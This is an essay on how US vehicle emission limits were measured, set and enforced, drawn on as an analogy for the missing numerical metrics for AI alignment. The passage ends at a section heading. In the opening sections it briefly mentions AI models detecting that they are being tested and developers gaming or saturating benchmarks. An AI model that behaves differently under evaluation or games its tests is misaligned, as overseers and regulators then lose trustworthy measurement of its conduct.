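# Measurable Limits in Vehicle Emissions Regulation and the Missing Metrics for AI Alignment

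## What a numerical standard needs, and what alignment means

Vehicle emission standards are legal limits on the pollution that a new car may release, measured by weight per mile driven. The newest US limits, called Tier 4, set an average that each manufacturer must meet across the vehicles it sells. For cars and light trucks, the average for nitrogen oxides and certain organic gases combined falls to 15 milligrams per mile in 2032, according to DieselNet, a reference site on engine emissions. A 2026 proposal from the federal Environmental Protection Agency, *Revision of Tier 4 Criteria Pollutant Standards, Part 1*, would delay the start of the programme from model year 2027 to 2029. The parties to this debate disagree about the size and timing of the limit, but they agree on the unit used to measure it.

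A regulator can tell a carmaker how much pollution per mile is too much, but no regulator can yet tell an AI developer how much misalignment is too much. Alignment is, roughly, the degree to which an AI system does what its developers and users intend, and misalignment is the shortfall. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) contrast AI with mature safety-critical industries, where a system often has to meet a numerical threshold for reliability. They write that computer scientists cannot yet give "robust, quantifiable assurances" that an AI system will avoid particular harmful behaviours. Whether the law could still set a numerical limit for some part of AI safety depends on which part it is and on what the limit has to do.

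### Three kinds of regulation

A performance standard sets a required result and lets the regulated firm choose how to achieve it. An emissions limit is the usual textbook example. Another is the American rule that containers for medicines and hazardous household products must be hard for children to open, which allows any cap that passes the test. The traditional alternative is a design standard, which specifies the equipment. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002), a report on a workshop of regulators and academics, treats the two as ends of a spectrum, because a rule about the performance of a single pump in a factory may leave the firm very little freedom.

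A technology-forcing standard is a performance standard that existing technology cannot meet, set so that firms must develop technology that can. In the early 1970s, when air bags were still in development, American safety regulators required cars to protect occupants in a crash without their having to do anything, such as fasten a belt. Congress took the same approach to exhaust in the 1970 Clean Air Act amendments. The number matters more in such a rule than in an ordinary performance standard, because the regulator cannot point to a product already on sale as an example of compliance.

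Management-based regulation requires a firm to plan for, monitor and document its own risks, but does not set the result it must achieve. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) give the example of the food-safety plans that American meat and poultry processors must keep. The plant lists the hazards at each stage of production, finds the points where it can control them, sets its own limit for each point and records whether it stays within those limits. Government inspectors can review the plan and records and take their own samples. Coglianese and Lazer argue that such rules work best where firms differ widely and their effects on society are hard to monitor. People make the same argument for using these rules on AI.

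The performance standard is not inherently the best of these instruments. Coglianese and colleagues found few studies of how well it works in practice, and The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, a later essay by Cary Coglianese, describes its superiority as largely theoretical. Governments can therefore still act without a number for alignment, but they lack the one instrument that would let them state the result they want and then demand more of it every few years.

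### What alignment means

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single general-purpose model can draft a letter, write software, answer a medical question or operate other programs. An evaluation is a structured test of what such a model can do or tends to do. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In others, people search by hand for ways to make the model misbehave.

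Definitions of alignment vary. Bengio and colleagues define it as a system's tendency to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) defines it as the work of building or modifying AI so that it meets intended behaviour, goals and values. Both usages are common, but a legal limit must be set at some level, and only a property, such as a tendency, can have a level. Alignment here therefore means the degree to which an AI system reliably pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is observing it.

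Each part of that definition is hard to measure. Developers and users may intend different things, and Bengio and colleagues add that the relevant intentions may instead belong to a community or to society as a whole. "Reliably" implies a failure rate, which needs a denominator, such as conversations, tasks, or days of unattended work. The clause about observation is the most difficult because every ordinary test involves observation.

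### Four things that go by the name of safety

Much confusion about measuring AI safety comes from using one word for four different things: capability, propensity, resistance to misuse, and harm in use. Suppose a model is very good at finding flaws in software. Capability is whether it can break into a bank's network. Propensity is whether it would break in without being told to, for example because that was the quickest way to finish another job. Alignment is a matter of propensity. Resistance to misuse is whether the model would refuse a criminal who asked for the break-in, even one who disguised the request. Getting past that refusal is called jailbreaking. Harm in use is measured by counting the break-ins that happen with the model's help and adding up the losses.

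These can vary independently. A weak model with bad tendencies may do little damage, and a highly capable one may behave well. A model that does whatever its user wants is aligned with that user, but it offers no protection if the user is a thief. Harm in use also depends on many facts outside the model, such as how many people have access to it and how quickly banks fix their software. A cap on capability would limit the possible harm but would not measure how the model is inclined to act. A good score for refusing to help criminals would be weak evidence of how the model behaves when no criminal is involved.

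The emissions limit is closest to a limit on tendencies because it applies to what the car emits while it is being driven, not to the car's top speed or the number of asthma cases in the city.

### Five requirements for a number

A number must meet five main requirements before it can serve as a legal limit: a defined quantity, a repeatable procedure, a known link to harm, outside verification that holds beyond the test, and room to tighten. This list draws on regulatory scholarship and American litigation over vehicle standards, but it is not established doctrine, and another writer might reasonably split or merge its items.

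Without a defined quantity, a firm and an inspector can both be honest and still disagree about whether the firm has complied. Coglianese and colleagues give the example of railway rules on trackside vegetation. One rule might require that the vegetation not become a fire hazard or block the view, while another might require that it stay at least three feet from the track. Both are performance standards, but an inspector can check only the second by measuring. The first depends on the inspector's judgment, and Coglianese and colleagues report that regulators and firms are often uneasy with that much discretion. A rule that "the model shall be aligned" would also depend on the inspector's judgment.

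Without a repeatable procedure, a firm can pass its own test, fail the government's, and have no way to find out why. The air-bag rule had this flaw because regulators specified a crash dummy but did not adequately specify its neck. Dummies with stiff necks and dummies with loose necks both qualified, although they would register different forces on the head. In 1972 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the dummy did not meet the statute's requirement of objectivity and sent the matter back to the agency. The agency had offered to excuse manufacturers whose bad results it traced to differences between dummies, but the judges rejected that too, because it would replace an instrument reading with an official's opinion. They would let a rule demand technology that did not yet exist, but only once there was a sound test for it.

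Firms may spend heavily to improve a figure without making anyone safer if the figure has no known link to harm. To choose the best emissions limit, a regulator has to know how people's health changes as emissions change, which Coglianese and colleagues call the dose-response relationship, a term from toxicology. The first child-resistant caps met their standard, but adults found them so hard to open that many left the bottle open afterwards, which increased the risk of poisoning, according to The Regulatory Review. Years passed before regulators wrote a test that covered adults too. Regulators often know the dose-response curve only roughly, and some set the limit at whatever level known technology can reach, but they at least need good grounds for thinking that a lower figure is better.

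For outside verification, somebody other than the manufacturer must be able to check the figure, and the figure must describe the product in ordinary use as well as on the test bench. Without both, the law controls only how the product performs in the test. Verification is easy for a factory chimney with a continuous monitor. It is harder for rare catastrophes such as reactor meltdowns, where engineers have to predict performance from a model because waiting to measure it would defeat the purpose. One workshop participant warned that firms in this position fall into "legitimate self-delusion", reading their own models more favourably than a disinterested person would. AI presents both cases, since people can count everyday misbehaviour but hope never to observe severe failures. Some AI models can also detect that they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, and Casper and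 Mindermann write that this erodes trust in the validity of some assessments.

Room to tighten means that the scale continues below today's limit and that each step down still makes a real difference. Workshop participants pointed out that performance standards give a firm no reason to do better than the law requires. Further progress therefore depends on the regulator lowering the limit, and without room to do so, the standard stays at its original level. The Tier 4 scale has plenty of room, since manufacturers certify their vehicles in categories that run from 170 milligrams per mile, for the heavier ones, down to zero. AI benchmarks have a poorer record. Casper and Mindermann describe a cycle in which researchers introduce new benchmarks and developers improve on them, game them and saturate them. Once a benchmark is saturated, the leading models all score near the maximum, so their scores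 no longer show which model is better.

### Proxies, construct validity and Goodhart's law

Regulators can seldom measure exactly what they care about, so they measure a proxy that stands in for it. Coglianese and colleagues give the example of the number of times a year that a nuclear power plant shuts down. A shutdown is not in itself a safety risk, and the count does not measure the risk of an accident. But a plant that shuts down often may well be having problems, and the count gives the regulator a chance to step in before an accident.

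Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property its makers say it measures. A perfectly repeatable test can still measure the wrong thing. Early American air-bag tests used dummies the size of an average adult man, and The Regulatory Review notes that air bags which met the standard put children and smaller adults at additional risk. Even if every laboratory in the country had obtained identical results, those results would have described the protection of average-sized men, when the purpose of the rule was to protect whoever was in the seat.

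The worry is greatest for properties that nobody can observe directly. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts alignment and similar attributes of AI with length and temperature, which have well-established rules of measurement. People have to infer much of what they want to know about an AI system from its behaviour, as psychologists infer intelligence or extraversion from answers to test items. There is no direct reading to compare such a test with, so the case for its validity has to rest on evidence and argument.

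Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people are rewarded for scoring well on it. A surprise arithmetic test is a fair guide to how much arithmetic a class knows. If the school's funding depends on the results, teachers will drill the kinds of question that come up, and scores will rise faster than knowledge even if nobody cheats. The Regulatory Review uses the phrase "teaching to the test" to describe firms that satisfy the letter of a performance standard at the expense of its purpose.

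A valid test can therefore become invalid without any change in its wording, and making it a legal requirement is likely to cause this. A research group's measure of how often a model deceives people may be informative while nothing depends on the result. Once permission to sell the model depends on it, the developer has every reason to train towards the measure. Developers are also well equipped to do so, because training consists of adjusting a model until it scores better on a mathematical objective. Bengio and colleagues point out that these objectives often capture only part of what developers want. For example, a model may learn by predicting the next word in a text when the aim is a product that gives accurate and helpful information. The training objective is already a proxy, and a legal metric for alignment would add a second.

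## How a car's exhaust becomes a figure in grams per mile

A car pollutes far more in its first minutes on a cold morning than later in the same trip. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported in *Review of Federal Test Procedure Modifications* (1993) that emission rates during a cold start can be 20 to 100 times those of a warm engine in normal running. A limit of 15 milligrams per mile therefore needs a test procedure that specifies which miles to count and how to collect and measure the exhaust, in enough detail for different laboratories to get comparable results. The main one for American cars and light trucks is the Federal Test Procedure, whose present outline dates from the 1975 model year.

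### On the rollers

Laboratory staff begin the test by running the car on the official test fuel to bring it to a standard condition. They then leave it with the engine off for 12 to 36 hours, at between 20 and 30 °C. Engineers call this a soak. By the end, the engine, oil and catalytic converter are all at room temperature, as they would be after a night in a garage.

The soak matters mainly because of the converter. It sits in the exhaust pipe and turns pollutants into less harmful gases, but it does little until it reaches about 600 °F (315 °C). EPA reported that the vast majority of a modern car's emissions on the test came in the first 10% of the test, about three minutes of driving.

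Staff push the cold car onto a chassis dynamometer, a machine with rollers under the driving wheels. The car stays in place while its wheels turn, and the rollers resist as a road would. The Code of Federal Regulations (2016), the official collection of US federal rules, requires the rollers to imitate a smooth, level, dry road with little or no wind. The machine also simulates the car's weight in steps, so cars that weigh 3,563 and 3,687 pounds when loaded both run as if they weighed 3,625.

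A driver then follows a prescribed trace of speed against time, called a driving cycle. This one is formally named the Urban Dynamometer Driving Schedule, and EPA's *Dynamometer Drive Schedules* also lists the common names "LA4" and "the city test". The driver starts the engine, puts the car in gear 15 seconds later, and begins accelerating 5 seconds after that. The trace lasts 1,372 seconds and covers about 7.5 miles of stop-and-go city driving. The driver then switches off the engine, waits about ten minutes, restarts it warm, and repeats the first 505 seconds. Leaving out the pause, the full drive covers 11.04 miles in 1,877 seconds, with an average speed of 21.2 miles per hour and a top speed of 56.7, according to DieselNet's *FTP-75*.

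### From gas to grams

A tester cannot work out how much pollutant a car emitted just by averaging its concentration at the tailpipe second by second. An accelerating engine puts out far more gas than an idling one, but the average would count each second equally.

Constant volume sampling accounts for changes in exhaust flow. A pump draws all of the exhaust through a wide tube, along with enough room air to keep the total flow steady. When the engine works harder, exhaust makes up more of that flow. A small, constant share of the mixture goes into a bag. Because the total flow stays the same, a gram of pollutant raises the concentration in the bag by the same amount whether the car emitted it at idle or at 50 miles per hour.

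Sampling starts when the engine starts. At 505 seconds the operators switch the flow to a second bag, and they use a third for the repeat after the pause. They keep filling the second bag for five seconds after the engine stops, because the last of the exhaust takes time to travel down the pipes. They also sample the room air so they can subtract any pollution already in it.

Analysers then measure the concentration of each pollutant in each bag, and the pollutant's mass is calculated from that. Suppose the pump moves 10 cubic metres a minute, or about 84 cubic metres in 505 seconds, and the cold-start bag contains 7.5 parts per million more nitrogen oxides than the room air. The car then contributed about 0.63 litres of nitrogen oxides to the 84 cubic metres, which is 1.2 grams at 1.91 grams per litre. The official calculation also corrects for humidity and other factors.

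### Three bags, one number

The procedure divides the drive into three phases, each with its own bag. In this invented example, the 1.2 grams just calculated came from the cold-start phase.

| Phase | Seconds | Miles | Grams (invented) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cold start | 505 | 3.59 | 1.2 |
| Stabilised | 867 | 3.86 | 0.1 |
| Hot start | 505 | 3.59 | 0.3 |

Some real trips begin with a cold engine and others with a warm one, so the official formula mixes two trips of about 7.5 miles each, one of each kind. In simplified notation, the formula in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Calculations; exhaust emissions* (2011) is:

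Y = 0.43 × (C + S) / (c + s) + 0.57 × (H + S) / (h + s)

Y is the final result in grams per mile. C, S and H are the grams from the cold-start, stabilised and hot-start phases, and c, s and h are the miles driven in them.

The stabilised grams appear in both halves of the calculation. The engine is warm after the first 505 seconds however the trip began, so the laboratory can measure the stabilised phase once and use the result for both trips, which saves another 867 seconds of driving. This is why DieselNet lists the weights as 0.43, 1.0 and 0.57, where the stabilised phase's weight is the sum of the other two.

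With the invented figures, the cold trip produces 1.3 grams over 7.45 miles, or 0.174 grams per mile. The warm trip produces 0.4 grams over the same distance, or 0.054 grams per mile. Multiplying the first figure by 0.43 and the second by 0.57 gives 0.075 and 0.031, which add up to 0.106 grams per mile.

An engineer who wanted to lower that figure would work on the cold start. Halving the cold-start grams would cut it by about a third, to 0.071 grams per mile, while halving the grams from the stabilised phase would cut it by only about 6%, even though that phase is the longest of the three.

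### How Los Angeles supplied the mile

California adopted the first test cycle for exhaust, the seven-mode test, in the early 1960s. It was a short pattern of idling, accelerating, cruising and slowing down. The federal government also used it and set limits for 1968 and 1969 models in parts per million, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Federal Exhaust Emission Certification Standards*.

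Parts per million is an awkward unit for measuring a car's emissions. A large engine and a small one may have the same concentration of pollutant in their exhaust, but the large one emits more exhaust and therefore more pollutant. Pumping extra air into the exhaust pipe also lowers the concentration without removing any pollutant, unless the rules correct for it. People in a city breathe the combined pollution from all its cars, so the mass a car emits is more closely related to harm than the concentration in its exhaust.

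Engineers also had to find out how people drove. For the early *Los Angeles traffic pattern survey*, researchers drove cars fitted with instruments through city traffic many times. They wanted to know how much time drivers spent accelerating, cruising, slowing and idling, because each affects what comes out of the tailpipe. Hass, Sweeney and Pattison (1966) described the next step in *Laboratory Simulation of Driving Conditions in the Los Angeles Area*. They used one car to work out a street route that represented a variety of morning rush-hour commutes, then used seven cars of different sizes to compare a new laboratory cycle with that route.

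The cycle in use today came from a 12-mile road route called LA 4. *Development of the Federal Urban Driving Schedule* (Kruse and Huls, 1973) explains how engineers recorded the speed profile of a typical drive along the route and shortened it to 7.5 miles, keeping features such as the average speed, the idling time and the number of stops. The finished trace has 18 stretches of driving, with idle periods of up to 39 seconds between them. The paper also reports how well emissions on the short version matched those on the full LA 4 schedule.

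The test adopted constant volume sampling and the new cycle with 1972 models, and from then on it measured mass directly. At first it was one drive from a cold start. The 1975 revision added the hot start and the weighting formula.

Each time the test changed, old results could no longer be compared with new ones. Regulators could not calculate from theory what a seven-mode result would have been on the new test, so they had to run cars through both. *Evolution of Federal Light-Duty Mass Emission Regulations* (Huls, 1973) describes how testers ran 30 cars built before emission controls through the seven-mode test and the 1972 test, and did much the same with 138 cars from model year 1970. They used another 90 cars to relate the 1972 test to the 1975 one. They also measured nitrogen oxide emissions from 245 cars from model year 1971 to find the average.

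The published limits from those years are misleading without the test procedure. The limit for hydrocarbons, which are mostly unburned fuel, rose from 2.2 grams per mile for 1971 models to 3.4 for 1972 models, and the limit for carbon monoxide rose from 23 to 39. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics notes that the 1972 limits were stricter despite the higher numbers, because the new test was more demanding. The nitrogen oxides limit rose from 3.0 to 3.1 in 1975 because of the change of test, and Huls describes the two limits as equivalent.

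### What somebody had to choose

While the gram in "grams per mile" is a standard unit of mass, the mile represents driving in Los Angeles traffic, on a flat road, in mild weather, with the car's accessories off. These conditions are conventions, and people could have chosen others.

Kuhler and Karstens (1978), in *Improved Driving Cycle for Testing Automotive Exhaust Emissions*, judged the 1972 cycle a good approximation but thought it needed changes, especially to its length and its weighting of the warm-up. They proposed a 445-second cycle that the car would drive twice. Sweden adopted the American trace but gave its two phases equal weight, according to DieselNet's *FTP-72 (UDDS)*.

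The weights given to cold and warm starts change the result considerably, even when the car and its exhaust are the same. The three invented bags above give 0.106 grams per mile under the official formula. They would give 0.174 if regulators had counted only trips from a cold start, 0.054 if they had counted only warm starts, and 0.114 if they had weighted the two equally.

By convention, the procedure counts all nitrogen oxides as if they were nitrogen dioxide, although much of what leaves an engine is nitric oxide, a lighter gas. The 1.91 grams per litre used earlier is therefore the density of nitrogen dioxide at room temperature.

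Conventions can also go out of date. Regulators set the recipe for the test gasoline in the early 1970s or before, when it resembled what drivers bought. Commercial gasoline then changed, and studies in the 1980s found that cars tended to pollute more on it than on the test fuel, particularly through evaporation. EPA responded by limiting how readily commercial gasoline could evaporate in summer, which brought it closer to the test fuel.

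EPA acknowledged in its 1993 report that no test can reasonably duplicate all the conditions in which people drive, and some of the driving that the cycle left out later caused serious trouble. A test cycle can still work as a convention if it is public, it is the same for every manufacturer, and cars that do better on it usually do better on the street. Anyone designing a numerical test for an AI model would also have to decide which tasks represent ordinary use. The early Los Angeles work, which relied on one car and morning commutes, suggests that a fairly rough answer is enough to start with, but it is much less clear what an AI test would measure in place of grams.

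### Why the figure counts as a measurement

A car gives off a certain mass of nitrogen oxides on a given drive whether or not anyone measures it. If two laboratories test the same drive and get different masses, at least one has made an error, and they can look for it, such as a leaking bag or a slow pump. Federal rules specify how and how often to calibrate the equipment. To calibrate an analyser, a technician feeds it a gas of known concentration and adjusts the reading to match.

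Fuel use provides a separate check on the exhaust measurements. Nearly all the carbon in gasoline leaves the car as carbon dioxide, with a little in carbon monoxide and unburned hydrocarbons. Burning a US gallon produces about 8.9 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so a car that emits 300 grams per mile uses a gallon about every 30 miles. A laboratory can compare this with the fuel use it measures with a meter or by weighing the tank. If the meter shows a gallon every 25 miles, some exhaust has probably escaped the sampler, or the flow measurement is wrong, and the figures for the other pollutants are suspect too. The comparison would not reveal a faulty nitrogen oxides analyser, which is one reason the calibration gases are also necessary. Regulators base official fuel economy figures on the same carbon calculation.

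Engineers distinguish between two kinds of agreement among repeated tests, which *Comparison of the Real-Driving Emissions (RDE)* (2024) defines. Repeatability is how closely results agree when the same people measure the same object with the same equipment over a short time. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when the place, the equipment and the people change. Two early studies of the 1975 test give figures for the variation between repeat tests: *Test Variability of Emission and Fuel Economy Measurements* (Paulsell and Kruse, 1974) and *A Treatise on Exhaust Emission Test Variability* (Juneja, Horchler and Haskew, 1977).

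| Study | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides | Carbon dioxide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paulsell and Kruse | ±6% | ±6% | ±3% | ±1% |
| Juneja and colleagues | ±19% | ±33% | ±9% | ±5% |

Juneja and colleagues' figures are larger, probably partly because they used cars at or near limits that were strict for the time. When a car emits very little, a small absolute difference between two tests becomes a large percentage. Their range also covers about 95% of repeat tests if the errors are normally distributed, which probably adds to the difference. They found that the car, the driver and the conditions in the room significantly affected hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, while nitrogen oxides and carbon dioxide depended more on how heavily the rollers loaded the car.

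With an error of 19%, a car whose true average was exactly at the study's hydrocarbon limit of 0.41 grams per mile could score anywhere from about 0.33 to 0.49 on a single test. A manufacturer that wanted nearly every test to come in under the limit would have to aim for an average of about 0.34. The error is substantial, but its size is known, so a manufacturer can plan for it and a regulator can decide how many tests to run before alleging a violation.

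Laboratories can also reduce the error. *Use of a Repeatable Car to Improve Intra-Lab Variability of Emissions Tests* (Lindner and Schrodt, 1993) describes how EPA's laboratory did so. Its staff ran a "repeatable car", used only as a diagnostic tool, at each of the laboratory's test sites. They tracked eleven readings per site as two-week averages and reviewed at least 44 charts a week, plus another 34 on equipment condition. If one site's readings drifted from the rest, they knew where to send a technician. The programme began in August 1990, and a 1991 comparison between laboratories showed that the differences between EPA's sites had fallen by 65%.

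Road tests give an idea of how much the fixed procedure reduces variation. In the 2024 comparison, seven European laboratories each drove the same Volkswagen Golf several times on local roads, using the same set of portable instruments. Even on the same route, nitrogen oxides varied by 23% from trip to trip (standard deviation relative to the mean), while carbon dioxide varied by only 2.9%. By the definition Juneja and colleagues used, the nitrogen oxide variation would be about ±45%, against their ±9% in the laboratory. This comparison is loose because it involves different cars some forty years apart.

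Even with good instruments, many disputes between regulators and carmakers ended up in court in the 1970s and 1980s, according to *A Historical Review of the U.S. Vehicle Emission Compliance Program* (He and Jin, 2017). EPA and its Californian counterpart had their own laboratories and over time showed that their data could withstand scrutiny from the industry's experts. The review also advises regulators to document every step of a test and to let the manufacturer watch.

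## How emission limits were set, checked and lowered

Laboratory tests can measure what a car emits, but they can't determine how much should be allowed. Congress set the limits in the Clean Air Act amendments of 1970, which required cuts of at least 90% in hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions by the 1975 model year and in nitrogen oxide emissions by the 1976 model year.

### From 90% to grams per mile

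A percentage cut is only definite once the starting level has been measured. For hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, Congress started from the emissions that federal rules permitted for 1970 models, as the D.C. Circuit explained in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a case about these limits. The published 1970 limits were 2.2 grams per mile of hydrocarbons and 23 of carbon monoxide, so a 90% cut would seem to give 0.22 and 2.3. EPA instead set the 1975 limits at 0.41 and 3.4.

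The change of test accounts for the difference. The 1970 limits applied to the seven-mode test, so engineers used the test fleets that Huls describes to convert them to the 1975 test. The converted limits are about 4.1 grams of hydrocarbons and 34 grams of carbon monoxide. *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (Chen, Abeles and colleagues, 2004), a study for California's air regulator, lists the same figures for 1970. A tenth of each is 0.41 and 3.4 grams.

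Nitrogen oxides had no federal limit in 1970, so regulators based the 1976 limit on the average emissions they had measured from 1971 models. They set it 90% below that average, at 0.4 grams per mile, which implies that the average was about 4 grams per mile.

If EPA had skipped this work and set its limits at a tenth of the published ones, its hydrocarbon limit would have been about half as high, which is stricter than Congress had voted for. A law that told AI developers to cut misalignment by 90% would fail at this stage, because nobody has a baseline measurement of misalignment from which to calculate the cut.

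### The fight over the 1975 limits

Congress knew that existing cars could not meet the limits, so it let manufacturers apply for a one-year suspension if they could show that they had tried in good faith and that the technology was not available. Volvo and four American companies applied in the spring of 1972. William Ruckelshaus, who ran EPA, turned them all down in May.

He had little direct evidence that they could comply. Manufacturers and their suppliers had submitted data on 500 test cars, of which only one met both limits, and no car had yet been driven the 50,000 miles for which the limits applied. The companies also knew little about each other's work. In 1969 the Justice Department had sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay emission controls. According to Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art*, a consent decree then forbade the industry to share research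 on them. Vinsel argues that nobody knew how far the technology had come until EPA's hearings and assessments established it.

EPA's staff predicted the missing figures, starting from each car's emissions at 4,000 miles. They raised that number to account for traces of lead in future gasoline, wear, and the likelihood that mass-produced cars would emit more than prototypes. They lowered it where a company had cut nitrogen oxides further than the 1975 rules required, since this tended to increase the other two pollutants. They also lowered it because the rules would let owners replace the catalytic converter once. General Motors had not tested the type of converter that EPA thought best, so the staff took emissions from General Motors cars without converters and estimated, mainly from Ford's results, what those cars would emit with one.

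In February 1973 the D.C. Circuit sent the decision back to Ruckelshaus. It accepted that he could rely on predictions, but wanted better support for his method. It also thought that wrongly refusing a suspension would do more damage than wrongly granting one. The National Academy of Sciences had estimated that a year's delay would add little pollution, because 1974 cars already had to emit 80% less hydrocarbons and 69% less carbon monoxide than cars without controls. The court was also concerned about fairness to Ford, which seemed to be ahead of other companies in meeting the limit. If EPA refused a suspension and then relaxed the limit at the last minute for a company that could not meet it, Ford would be left with a car that was more expensive and worse to drive.

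By the new hearings in March, the evidence had improved. Six General Motors cars had completed 50,000 miles; three still met the limits and two more came close. Ruckelshaus found in his second decision, printed in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973), that models making up 66% of sales would almost certainly pass. He granted the suspension anyway, mainly because the industry would have had to fit some ten million converters in its first year of making them. For 1975 he set interim limits of 1.5 grams of hydrocarbons, 15 of carbon monoxide and 3.1 of nitrogen oxides. Cars for California, about a tenth of the market, had to meet limits of 0.9, 9.0 and 2.0. He expected these stricter limits to require converters and so give every company some practice. *The auto pollution muddle* (White, 1973)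 reports that all sides promptly condemned the compromise.

The parties disputed whether companies could meet the limits, but nobody proposed a different unit for measuring pollution from a car. General Motors stated the limits to Congress in grams per mile, as EPA did, and Ford's counter-offer to the agency was 1.6 grams of hydrocarbons and 19 of carbon monoxide per mile.

But the same number could be strict or lenient depending on which cars had to meet it, after how many miles and with what maintenance. The parties agreed on the unit, grams per mile, but still had to settle these rules. General Motors proposed a limit of 0.76 grams of hydrocarbons for California, which Ruckelshaus found hard to compare with other proposals because it assumed a much looser certification procedure. California required 90% of cars coming off the production line to meet its limits, so he thought its 0.9 grams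 was close in strictness to the federal 0.41, which then applied only to prototypes. The National Academy thought the larger companies might meet the limits in 1975 if the rules let them average the results of production cars.

Some also doubted that the limits were worth meeting. Ernest Starkman, a General Motors vice president, told senators in 1972 that protecting health did not seem to require such low levels. Chen and colleagues find that the industry objected more to the cost than to the technical difficulty or the lack of need. They also find that manufacturers tended to overestimate the cost and regulators to underestimate it, with manufacturers making the larger errors.

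Most manufacturers fitted converters to their 1975 cars. Air bags, which regulators had tried to require at about the same time, did not become compulsory for nearly 20 years. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, attribute the contrast to politics and to how the agencies carried out the two rules, not to air bags being more complex or expensive. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, think this explanation pays too little attention to how the technology was developed, particularly where carmakers had to work jointly with suppliers. On either account, an agreed number was not enough by itself to get the technology built.

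### A faulty measurement of city air

The nitrogen oxides limit had a different problem. Congress intended the exhaust limits to help cities meet separate limits on pollution in the air, which were set to protect health. EPA (1971) had set the air limit for nitrogen dioxide at an annual average of 100 micrograms per cubic metre, based largely on a late-1960s study of respiratory illness among schoolchildren in Chattanooga, Tennessee.

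The official method of measuring nitrogen dioxide was to bubble air through a liquid for 24 hours and measure how much of the gas the liquid had caught. EPA assumed that the liquid always caught 35%. In April 1973 Stanley Greenfield, the agency's head of research, told the Senate Committee on Public Works that the true share ranged from just over 70% at low concentrations to just over 10% at high ones. Readings were therefore about twice the true level in fairly clean air and about a third of it in very dirty air.

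State officials had already told EPA that they thought the method for measuring nitrogen dioxide was wrong, and the agency spent a year checking levels at about 200 sites with several other instruments. EPA had believed that 47 regions exceeded the limit. By the new readings, only Los Angeles and Chicago did, while the instruments disagreed about Denver and Salt Lake City. Ruckelshaus told the senators that a 90% cut in nitrogen oxides from cars was not necessary at that time, and asked Congress to let EPA choose the figure.

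The health limit stayed in place, but the reference method changed. For one month in Chattanooga, a second type of instrument had run alongside the official one, and the two agreed fairly well at around 100 micrograms. Greenfield thought the right number might be 90 or 110, but saw no reason to abandon the limit. EPA reviewed the annual limit and kept it in *Retention of the National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Nitrogen Dioxide* (1985). EPA's *Measurement Principle and Calibration Procedure for the Measurement of Nitrogen Dioxide* specifies the new reference method, chemiluminescence, in which an instrument measures the light from a chemical reaction with the gas.

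Congress eventually relaxed the original exhaust limit of 0.4 grams per mile. By December 1973 the Senate was discussing a limit of 2 grams, and one senator said he understood that EPA regarded this as enough to protect health, according to the Congressional Record. In 1977 Congress set the limit at 1.0 gram from 1981 and kept 0.4 only as a research objective, according to the magazine Resources. The faulty monitors were one reason for the change, but the National Academy had also warned that the equipment for controlling nitrogen oxides could raise fuel consumption, and the industry was lobbying hard for relief.

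None of this cast doubt on the exhaust test, and any competent laboratory could still confirm that a car emitted 0.4 grams per mile. But the senators lost much of their reason for demanding that figure, because far fewer cities had a nitrogen dioxide problem than they had believed. A well-defined limit can still have a weak link to harm, and the weakness may come from an instrument that does not measure the product.

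### Checking prototypes, new cars and old ones

Manufacturers sell millions of cars a year, and a laboratory can test only a small number of them. The federal system therefore checks cars at several stages, starting with certification before a model goes on sale.

In the 1970s, manufacturers drove some prototypes for 50,000 miles to see how their emissions rose with wear. They drove others for only 4,000 miles and used the first group's results to predict what these would emit at 50,000. Suppose a car in the first group emits 0.25 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles and 0.35 at 50,000. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a deterioration factor of 1.4. A similar prototype that emits 0.28 grams per mile at 4,000 miles passes, because its predicted emissions of 0.39 are under the limit of 0.41. One that emits 0.30 is under the limit when tested but fails because its predicted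 emissions are 0.42.

EPA can check the manufacturer's results by calling in a prototype and running a confirmatory test at its own laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan. If the results differ, EPA's are the official ones.

Engineers build and adjust prototypes with care, so the cars that customers buy may pollute more. In 1973 California was already testing cars from the assembly line, but the federal agency had not yet worked out how to do so. In 1976 the agency issued rules for "selective enforcement audits", which allowed it to order a manufacturer to pick new cars from the line and test them.

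The 1970 law also made manufacturers responsible for cars already on the road. EPA can order a recall if it finds that a substantial number of cars of one type exceed the limits despite proper use and maintenance. Selling cars that violated the limits could also bring a fine of up to $10,000 per car, according to Chen and colleagues.

Recalls were one of the manufacturers' main worries at the 1973 hearings. Chrysler said that up to 40% of its converters had failed in testing, and Ford said it feared legal liability. Ruckelshaus replied that the companies were counting almost any physical damage as a failure. His staff compared five melted or cracked converters with fourteen intact ones and found no statistically significant difference in how well they worked. One badly melted converter, which Chrysler had presented as an example of failure, still removed 70% of the hydrocarbons and 90% of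 the carbon monoxide. EPA could use test results to respond to a photograph of a ruined converter because both sides accepted the same measurement.

Manufacturers must now also test customers' cars routinely, once at around 10,000 miles and again at 50,000 or more. If the emissions from cars of one type average at least 1.3 times the limit and at least half of the cars fail, the manufacturer must run more rigorous tests, which can lead to a recall. These checks cover a car from prototype to old age, but for decades they mostly repeated the same kind of laboratory test, a weakness that Volkswagen later exploited.

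### How the limits came down

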